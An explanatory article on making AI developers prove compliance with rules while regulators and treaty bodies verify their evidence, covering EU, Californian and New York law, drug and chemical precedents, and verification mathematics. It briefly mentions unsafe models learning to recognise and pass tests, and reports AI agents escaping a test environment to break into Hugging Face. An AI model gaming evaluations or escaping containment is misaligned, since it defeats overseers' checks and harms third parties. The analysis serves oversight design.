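# Placing the burden of proof on AI developers and having verifiers audit their evidence

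## How developers produce the evidence and verifiers check it

One way to enforce rules on advanced artificial intelligence is to place the burden of proof on AI developers, the companies or state bodies that build AI systems. The developer must produce evidence that it has followed a rule, and a verifier checks that evidence. The verifier can be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor acting for others. In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence leaves a question open, and here that side is the developer.

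Placing the burden of proof on developers is attractive because verifiers usually have fewer staff, less computing power and less knowledge of the system than the developers they check. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the makers of the most capable AI models, to request access to those models and to evaluate them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that do not comply. The unit that exercises these powers has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, puts the whole office at about 145 staff and says that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150. Hiring is slow, largely because the EU pays less than the private sector does for AI work.

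Verifiers have less computing power than developers, and hiring more staff would not change that. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that a verifier that checked how a model was trained by repeating the whole process would need as much computing power as the developer had used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and mass deployment of leading models as billion-dollar undertakings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest kind of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding several million dollars a year. On these figures, checking a developer's evidence would cost a small fraction of what it costs to train and deploy a leading model, but how well the checking works depends on the kind of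 evidence.

### From the rule to the verdict

The process begins with a rule about something a verifier can examine. Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a requirement that developers test a model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely. The developer then makes a claim about a particular system, such as that it tested this model in March, with these tests, and the model scored below the limit. The claim has to be this specific because no record could contradict a general assurance that the company takes testing seriously.

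The developer then gives the verifier the evidence behind the claim, and the verifier checks it in two ways. It looks for inconsistencies, such as dates in the test report that don't fit when the model existed, or computing time in the training records that doesn't fit the number of chips the developer owns. It also does spot checks, closely examining a sample of items that the developer could not have predicted. A developer that forges its records has to make them all agree with one another and forge every one well, because it doesn't know which ones the verifier will examine, and the verifier needs to find only one bad item.

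The verifier then accepts the claim, rejects it, or asks for more evidence. Asking for more evidence is probably the most common outcome, and it sends both sides back to an earlier step. Someone other than the verifier may make the final decision. For example, a regulator may rule based on an outside auditor's review.

The AI Office followed this pattern in late August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Each request must set a deadline and state the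 fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The documents were headed "Simple request for information", which Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* made them sound less serious than they were.

A verifier could instead write its own tests and form its own view without relying on the developer's paperwork. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes closest to this. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Such testing can find problems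 that a developer had not noticed and so was unlikely to have included in its own file.

But few verifiers have such a budget, and even this one needs developers to give it access. Testing from outside also has limits that money does not remove. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who examines only public products will miss systems that a developer runs in private, and will learn little about how the developer trained a model. A dishonest developer might also recognise the verifier's queries and answer them with a better-behaved system. To answer questions about the past, the verifier needs records that only the developer has.

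Most proposals mix the two approaches. The European scheme keeps the regulator's own evaluation as a fallback, and auditors reproduce the company's tests themselves at the second of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues define. The burden of proof changes who must do most of the work and who suffers if nobody does it.

### What the developer hands over

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of data for weeks or months. After each batch of data, a program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. Nobody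 can yet tell what a model can do by inspecting its finished weights, so developers test it. In such a test, called an evaluation, the tester gives the model tasks, such as exploiting a set of software flaws, and scores what it does.

Test results are the most familiar kind of evidence. They bear directly on people's worries about what the model can and will do. But they cover only the tasks the tester chose and depend on how much effort the tester put in, so a low score may come from either a weak model or a weak test.

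Training records cover the data, settings, code and checkpoints from a model's training run. A verifier could use them to work out how much computing the run used, whether the data contained forbidden material, or how much of the training used a particular method. The records are much better evidence of how the developer trained the model than of what the model will do. Shavit notes that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's practical abilities from the scale of its training.

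Developers can bring their evidence together in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. A safety case may include test results and training records, but the developer also has to explain why they show that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them, so they have to judge the reasoning as well as the facts. Buhl and colleagues write that developers and regulators still need to build the capacity to review safety cases well, so verifiers need experts even when the burden of proof is on developers.

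### Authentic, complete, sufficient

The verifier has to determine whether any evidence the developer provides is authentic, complete and sufficient. Evidence is authentic if it is what the developer claims it to be, complete if nothing relevant has been left out, and sufficient if it is enough to support the conclusion. Evidence can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

Suppose a rule forbids developers from training language models on code that exploits security flaws. A developer claims it used no such code, and gives the verifier 900,000 files that it says are its training data and a report of a search that found no exploit code in them.

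The files might come from a different, cleaner model, or the developer might have deleted problematic passages after the training run. In either case, the evidence is not authentic, and it doesn't matter how well the verifier searches it.

Genuine evidence can still be incomplete. Suppose the verifier has repeated parts of the training run from the records and reached the checkpoints the developer saved. The developer may still have trained on a million files but handed over only 900,000, keeping the 100,000 from a short final stage of training on another server. The verifier would not discover this by checking a random 1,000 of the files it holds, or even by reading all 900,000. Baker and colleagues describe a related limit on their methods, which can cover a rule on 90% of a leading model's training data but may not cover a rule on all of it. A developer could break the stricter rule with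 a small amount of computing that large-scale monitoring is not designed to detect.

Even if the developer hands over the whole million, the evidence can be authentic and complete without establishing the claim. The search may have used the names of known exploits and missed the same code under other names or in the middle of a textbook chapter. A true claim might also not settle the worry behind the rule, because a model that never saw exploit code might learn to write it from ordinary programming. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem for whoever writes the rule.

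Authenticity comes first in this order because someone who can alter the evidence can make it support any account. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a grading scheme for audits of AI agents. Under this scheme, a regulator-appointed auditor who runs the audited company's own model on logs the company itself reported receives an overall grade of zero, despite the regulator's mandate.

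Sufficient evidence can become outdated. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) observes that legislators write rules for whole classes of model, whereas an audit shows only that one model met the rule on one date. When the provider replaces that model, the rule still applies, but the old evidence doesn't cover the new model. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

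Evidence that satisfies the law may not satisfy a verifier who asks these questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of behaviour can verify, argues that a provider can comply with a statute through internal reviews and its own attestations even though outsiders cannot check the underlying claim. A law that accepts a form of evidence should also give someone the access needed to test it, but laws do not always do so.

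### A regulator over a company, one state over another

The two main settings for this arrangement are domestic, where a government checks companies inside its borders, and international, where a state or treaty body checks another state, which may in turn have to answer for its companies. In both, Shavit calls the developer the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. He assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party can be deterred, and a decent chance of detection may be enough to keep it honest.

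A verifier should expect cheating where its checks are weakest. Suppose it would catch forged records 95% of the time and hidden training data 20% of the time. A developer bent on cheating will hide data, so the verifier's chance of catching the developer is 20%, however good the tests for forgery are. Baker and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme, under which verifiers check whether models were produced as claimed, whether they have the required properties and whether any large-scale computing went undeclared. They add that a developer could also cheat by combining several small violations.

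The amount and kind of cheating the verifier should expect depend on the setting. A company that misleads the verifier will most likely report only its favourable results, or write a policy its staff do not follow. Courts can fine or prosecute it, and laws can require it to keep records. A state can do much more, such as silencing whistleblowers, ordering its intelligence services to tamper with chips, or making several firms each contribute a few chips to a secret training run so that no firm's share looks suspicious.

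Brundage and colleagues rank their audit levels roughly by how much auditors trust the party they are auditing. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At the next, they rely mainly on direct evidence but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At the top level, the conclusions should hold even against a well-funded and determined cheater, as would be needed to verify American and Chinese cooperation on safety standards. In January 2026 they judged the top level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They also accept that domestic regulators may one day need it if AI systems become dangerous enough, so the milder assumption about companies depends as much on the current stakes as on the companies' character.

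Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that if states give each other physical access to data centres, inspections can often stand in for technical methods that do not exist yet. They also argue that much of what they propose for treaties would serve domestic regulation. States have granted such access before. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance about American ones. The inspectorate would not need to be vast. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a large rule-breaking training run anywhere in the world with 90% probability, assuming that the world has ten million AI chips and that logging works on each of them. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material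 to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

### Where the proposal came from

Engineers and regulators in other fields have long worked this way, but the argument for AI took shape in 2023. In an online forum post that April, *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to the way people had begun to talk about evaluations, in which independent testers had to find evidence of danger and a model counted as safe if they found none. Akash wanted companies to show that their models were safe, partly because developers would have more money, expertise and access than any outside group. Tests might also miss some dangers, so finding none should not reassure anyone. The proposal was based on drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to run trials before it may sell a drug.

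Shavit's paper, from the same year, approached the problem from computer security and took the terms Prover and Verifier from that field. He focused on whether a developer had broken a rule in a training run, a narrower question than safety, and designed a system of chip logs and training records that the developer could use to show it had not. A company can in principle show fairly exactly what it did with its chips, but showing that a model is safe is a far more open-ended task. The evidence developers can offer for safety at present is hard to call proof.

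In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose that the regulator name the categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and that the developer show its activities stay below it. As an illustration, they suggest a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. They accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the organisation, such as its information security. They cite the precedent of nuclear power, where a reactor's designer has to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can calculate this frequency because they understand how reactors fail. AI developers don't yet have a comparable basis for calculating their risks, so they would find it hard to support a claim of being below 1 in 100,000 with evidence.

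*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) groups Buhl and colleagues' safety cases with several other schemes, including markets in which developers would have to buy compliance services from private regulators. These schemes share the premise that providers know more about their models than regulators do, and should therefore carry the risk of demonstrating compliance. The paper proves that its own version, a mechanism meant to spare the regulator noisy testing of samples, can deliver its guarantee for some kinds of rule but not for others.

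## What happens when the evidence falls short

A rule that places the burden of proof on one side also needs a standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be. American courts set the two separately. Someone suing for money usually carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Placing the burden on AI developers therefore still leaves the standard to be decided. A developer that must show its model is "plausibly" safe may have an easier time than one whose regulator can stop a release on mere suspicion, even though only the first carries the burden.

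### How sure the verifier has to be

A verifier can make two mistakes. It can approve an unsafe system, which causes a loss L, or refuse a safe one, which costs the world a benefit B. Let p be the probability that the system is safe, given all the evidence. Approval then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and refusal has an expected cost of p × B. The verifier should approve when the first cost is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

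p > L / (L + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, as in a civil court. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which puts the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%. If approving an unsafe AI system is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the verifier needs to be 99% sure. Because the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, different dangers need different standards. *Affirmative safety* gives illustrative risk ceilings ranging from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI systems.

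Suppose a regulator approves a system only if the probability that it is safe meets a 99% threshold, and believes before testing that 90% of systems like this one are safe. Safe systems pass its test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 of the 900 safe ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. A system that passes is safe with probability 855/875, or 97.7%. This is below the threshold, so the regulator should refuse the system even though it passed.

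The developer can still reach 99% with better evidence. A test that unsafe systems passed less than about 8.6% of the time would be enough. A second test as good as the first would also be enough, raising the probability to 99.5%, if the two tests failed independently. If unsafe systems that pass the first test also pass the second for the same reason, the second pass adds no evidence.

Now suppose that unsafe systems learn to pass 60% of the time, perhaps because they can recognise the test. The probability that a passing system is safe falls to 855/915, or 93.4%. The regulator might not notice, because the share of all systems that pass rises only from 87.5% to 91.5% and each pass looks the same as before.

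The burden of proof is really on the developer only if the threshold is higher than the verifier's confidence before it has seen any evidence. If that confidence is 90%, a developer that submits nothing loses with a threshold of 99% but wins with a threshold of 80%.

In practice, nobody knows L or B well. The developer collects much of B while other people bear most of L, so a developer that chooses its own threshold will tend to set it too low. A regulator may set it too high, because the public blames regulators for disasters they permitted and rarely hears about useful products they delayed.

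### Why silence can count against the developer

A developer with unfavourable results may prefer to submit nothing. In 1981, the economists Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed that staying silent can fail even when no law forces disclosure. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie about it.

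Suppose every developer has a safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the verifier at first assumes that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50. Every developer above 50 then has a reason to publish its score. Only those below 50 stay silent, and their average is 25, so the verifier lowers its estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the verifier treats silence as a score of zero and only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

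Unravelling depends on the verifier knowing that the developer has a score. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed what happens when the developer might not have one. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the test, and the verifier can't tell which. Developers with scores below 33 then do best by staying silent. The silent group consists of the quarter who have no score, whose systems would average 50 if tested, and another quarter who are hiding scores that average about 17. The verifier's best estimate for each of them is 33, so a developer with a score of 20 gains by hiding it. If only one developer in a hundred had no score, the cut-off for staying silent would fall to about 9.

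A regulator can learn more from missing evidence if it requires every developer to run a particular test and keep the result. Having no result is then itself a breach of the rule, and a developer hiding a bad result can no longer pass for one that innocently never ran the test. This works less well for evidence the regulator did not think to require.

A verifier may also have only enough staff to check one of the developer's claims. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a version of this problem in which a speaker knows two facts and the listener can check only one. Suppose a system has two safety scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and deserves approval if they add up to at least 100. A verifier that always checks the first score and approves at 50 or above will be wrong 25% of the time. If the developer chooses which score the verifier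 checks and the bar stays at 50, the error rate is still 25%, and every error is a wrongful approval. Raising the bar to 67 under this second rule lowers the error rate to about 17%.

The developer will show its better score, so the verifier should require a higher score than it would if it could see both. If the score shown is below 67, the verifier can infer that the hidden one is too. Likewise, when a developer chooses the tests in its safety report, the verifier should give good results less credit than it would if someone else had chosen the tests.

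### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Nobody can currently prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so critics object that a literal burden of proof would effectively ban AI development. They also object that looser versions might require developers to file thousands of pages that only a company with a compliance department could produce, or to prove some narrow property of the model that has little to do with its dangers.

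The usual reply is that regulators would demand evidence that meets a stated standard, and that other industries meet such standards without proving that nothing can go wrong. For example, *Affirmative safety* cites the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks people already face.

This reply answers the objection to the burden itself, but the objection applies again when someone has to choose the standard. Suppose a regulator read the 1 in 100,000 ceiling as a demand for 99.999% confidence that a system is safe. Starting from 90% confidence, a developer relying on a single pass-or-fail test would need one that unsafe systems passed no more than about once in 11,700 attempts. To show that the test was that good, someone would have to try it on tens of thousands of systems known to be unsafe, and no such collection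 exists. Other kinds of evidence might help, but *Affirmative safety* conceded in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A standard that strict would amount to a ban until the science improved. A 99% standard might not, and a developer could also lower the threshold by making L smaller, for example by releasing a model only to a few vetted customers.

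The cost of compliance is a separate worry. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, argued that companies should be responsible for proving that their AI systems work as claimed. It reported that some commenters, including OpenAI, strongly supported licensing the riskiest models. But it also recorded the concern that compulsory licences would protect established companies from new competitors, and described certifying every AI system as impractical. A rule limited to the few companies that train the largest models avoids much of that problem, since those companies can afford to comply.

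### Drugs, chemicals and Iraq's weapons

American drug law comes closest to the full arrangement. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA must refuse if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. Since 1962, the company has also had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, although a 1997 law allows it to accept one with confirmatory evidence. Under the usual statistical test, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two.

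Drug companies often fall short at first. Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new kinds of drug, made between 2000 and 2012, in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014). The FDA approved half of them on first submission and 73.5% in the end. Many of the failed first applications left questions open, such as whether the company had chosen the right dose. The companies that later succeeded had to answer those questions while their drugs stayed off the market, which gave them a strong reason to produce the missing evidence. So the burden of proof did not work as a ban, even though the standard was demanding.

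The FDA also avoids much of the difficulty that Dye described. A company has to file its plans before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, so the agency knows which trials to ask about. Doctors who rely on medical journals have no such list. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

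The FDA's method is strongest at estimating error rates, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. Drug trials compare randomly chosen groups of patients, so statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would appear to work. AI developers have no comparable figure for how often a dangerous model would pass their tests, and that figure was responsible for the drop from 97.7% to 93.4% in the earlier example.

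The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, also puts the burden on companies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with a dossier of safety data, under the slogan "no data, no market". The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks mainly whether the dossier is complete, and later examines the quality of the data in only some dossiers. The law originally required it to examine at least 5% of them, and it checked 1,130 in 2013, according to its summary of that year's work. The minimum rose to 20% in 2019, according to the legal news site JD Supra. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of full registrations.

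Many of the dossiers ECHA checked were deficient. According to Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, results that ECHA published in February 2019 showed that it had asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases, or 74%. For 2025, Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports 208 data requests from 214 checks. These figures are a poor guide to the average dossier because ECHA concentrated on registrations with potential gaps, as ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* notes. The same article reports that nearly all of 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of joint submissions broke the rules.

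REACH legally places the burden of proof on the company, but a company with a poor dossier can usually go on selling its chemical while ECHA asks for more. In 2025 the agency received 241 replies to its requests, including some from earlier years, and found 70% of them sufficient. For the rest, Product Safety Letter reports, it urged national authorities to take enforcement action. Unravelling can't work under those conditions, because the agency doesn't treat a gap in the dossier as bad news until years later, if it ever checks.

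In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to submit a full account of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. In January 2003 the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that much of it repeated earlier documents. Iraq had declared making about 8,500 litres of anthrax and said that it had destroyed all of it in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence of this. An Iraqi air force document also suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Blix said that, without evidence to the contrary, the inspectors had to assume that these bombs were unaccounted for.

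The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, and found no sign that it had started making them again. Iraq had destroyed much of the stockpile in secret and without adequate records, so it had little evidence to offer when the Council demanded proof. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons.

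Iraq's missing records were weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that a disarmed Iraq would have failed to produce good records 80% of the time and an armed Iraq 95% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should then have raised the probability of hidden weapons only from 50% to 54% when the records were missing. An AI developer that never logged its training runs could likewise be unable to show that it had broken no rules. Verifiers can prevent this by setting record-keeping requirements before training begins.

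Iraq's failure to prove its case contributed to a war, although Blix had wanted to go on inspecting and his teams had carried out more than 700 inspections without finding active programmes. The threshold formula leaves out harms such as war, because the only downside of refusal it counts is the lost benefit of a safe system. An AI treaty would need to provide for a milder response to an open question, such as further inspection or a halt to the disputed activity. Otherwise a developer's poor record-keeping could have consequences far out of proportion to the danger.

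### What AI laws require as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains one explicit burden of proof. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission must reject arguments that aren't substantiated well enough. Doubt therefore counts against the developer, although the only consequence is that the extra duties apply.

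Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the leading companies have agreed to do this by following the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. In the Model Report, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions that would invalidate this justification. Companies that have not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that they meet their legal duties.

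The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Office's scrutiny, so it largely chooses the standard of proof it will meet. If the Office finds the report inadequate, it can investigate and fine the developer. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are strong powers, but the model can stay on sale until someone uses them. The European scheme therefore resembles REACH more than drug approval.

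California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

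Lawmakers softened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Under the final law, a company can commit a violation by ignoring its framework or misleading the public about it, but not merely because its evidence fails to show that a model is safe.

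If California thinks a developer has been reckless, the state has to prove it. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims include public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Records that OpenAI had to keep or publish may help California meet its burden as the plaintiff, but gaps in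 them will not decide the case by themselves.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many of its duties resemble California's, and the extra ones fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also keep an unredacted copy of any document they redact for five years, which should help a verifier later find out what a company left out.

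New York has already opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks companies submit.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the statement's contents as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, none of which concern safety. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to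 missing or non-compliant documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. As in California, the company chooses the risk thresholds in its framework, so it could set a lenient threshold, report honestly that its model met it, and comply with the Act.

Illinois will add mandatory independent audits at the start of 2027, but Congress may still change all of these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the United States still had no comprehensive federal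 law on AI at the beginning of December.

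## When a proof is cheaper to check than to produce

Thirty-six people enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models. They can review the evidence developers send them only if checking it takes far less work than producing it. Mathematicians have proved that checking does take far less work for some claims about calculations. The simplest example is checking the multiplication of two matrices, which are tables of numbers.

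### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, A and B, by the standard method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or 10^12 multiplications if n is 10,000. Suppose a developer hands over A, B and a third matrix C, and claims that C is the product of A and B. A verifier could check this by repeating the multiplication, but in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation.

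The verifier makes a column r of 10,000 random entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result. It also multiplies C by r. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. Each of these three products takes only n² = 10^8 multiplications, so the whole check takes 3 × 10^8.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, it has at least one wrong entry, say in the seventh column. Whatever the other random entries are, at most one of the two possible values for the seventh entry of r can hide that error, so the check catches it at least half the time. Twenty checks with fresh random columns take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, about 1/170 of the work of recomputing the product, and miss a wrong answer less than once in a million.

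The developer has to hand over C before the verifier picks r. A developer that knew r in advance could easily construct a false C that gave the right answer for that one column.

The verifier can further reduce its chance of missing an error by drawing its random numbers from a larger range. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal for verifying the outputs of language models, uses exact arithmetic in a finite number system, where a single check misses an error with probability of at most one divided by the number of values in the system. With 2^61 values, one check would miss a wrong product less than once in 10^18 times.

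Freivalds' check matters for AI because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, both in training and in use. How much work the check saves depends on the shape of the matrices. A chatbot that writes one reply for one user multiplies each weight matrix by a single column at a time, and *Maverick* points out that the check then takes about as much work as the calculation itself. The check does save work when a system processes many columns together, as in training. A verifier that will check the same weights many times can also do most of its work once in advance. Each later check on a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix then takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. This works only if the developer never learns the verifier's random numbers.

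*Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed ten such checks on three kinds of chip and found that the time they took, as a share of the original calculation's time, fell in proportion to 1/n. But the proportional saving in time is smaller than the saving in multiplications, because manufacturers design AI chips for large, dense products. The chips run the thin products in Freivalds' check less efficiently, especially in a low-precision number format common in AI.

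Rounding causes more trouble because Freivalds' argument assumes exact arithmetic, while AI chips keep only a few digits and round after each step. The order of the steps then affects the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Even when the developer is honest, two runs on different chips can therefore produce slightly different matrices, so the verifier has to accept answers that nearly match.

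*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance by measuring how far correct products stray on a particular chip. In one test the tolerance was about 0.0006 and a corrupted product was off by 0.002, so the check caught it easily. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation in a neural network. However, a developer could still make changes within the tolerance, and small changes in one layer may grow in later ones. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't cover such errors.

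Recomputing may also come to take fewer steps. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible method of multiplying matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For n = 10,000 that is 10^9 steps, which is fewer than the 6 × 10^9 that the twenty checks take but more than a single check of the stronger kind takes. These counts leave out constant factors, which could make the new method slower than the standard one at any size developers use.

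### Proving that something is absent

Some claims come with a short piece of evidence that settles them. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate, and NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a certificate that a verifier can check in a reasonable time and no false claim does. The verifier doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the certificate or know how they found it. Finding it may have taken vastly longer than checking it.

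The claim "some input makes this neural network give a forbidden output" has a short certificate, which is the input itself. The verifier checks it by running the network on it once. Nobody knows of short certificates that work in general for the opposite claim, that no such input exists. This limit applies to certificates but not to proofs in general, although people often conclude from it that a developer can prove that a danger is present but never that it is absent.

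*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson soon found a simple example. A prover claims that two diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles its dots, and asks the prover which diagram it picked.

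If the diagrams are different, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled version doesn't reveal the coin toss, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of a false claim surviving twenty rounds is less than one in a million. Diagrams with 50 dots have about 3 × 10^64 possible rearrangements, and after twenty correct answers the verifier has ruled them all out without searching through them.

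Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Reversing a yes-or-no answer takes no extra memory, so if a claim in this class has an interactive proof, its opposite does too. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge draw on this result.

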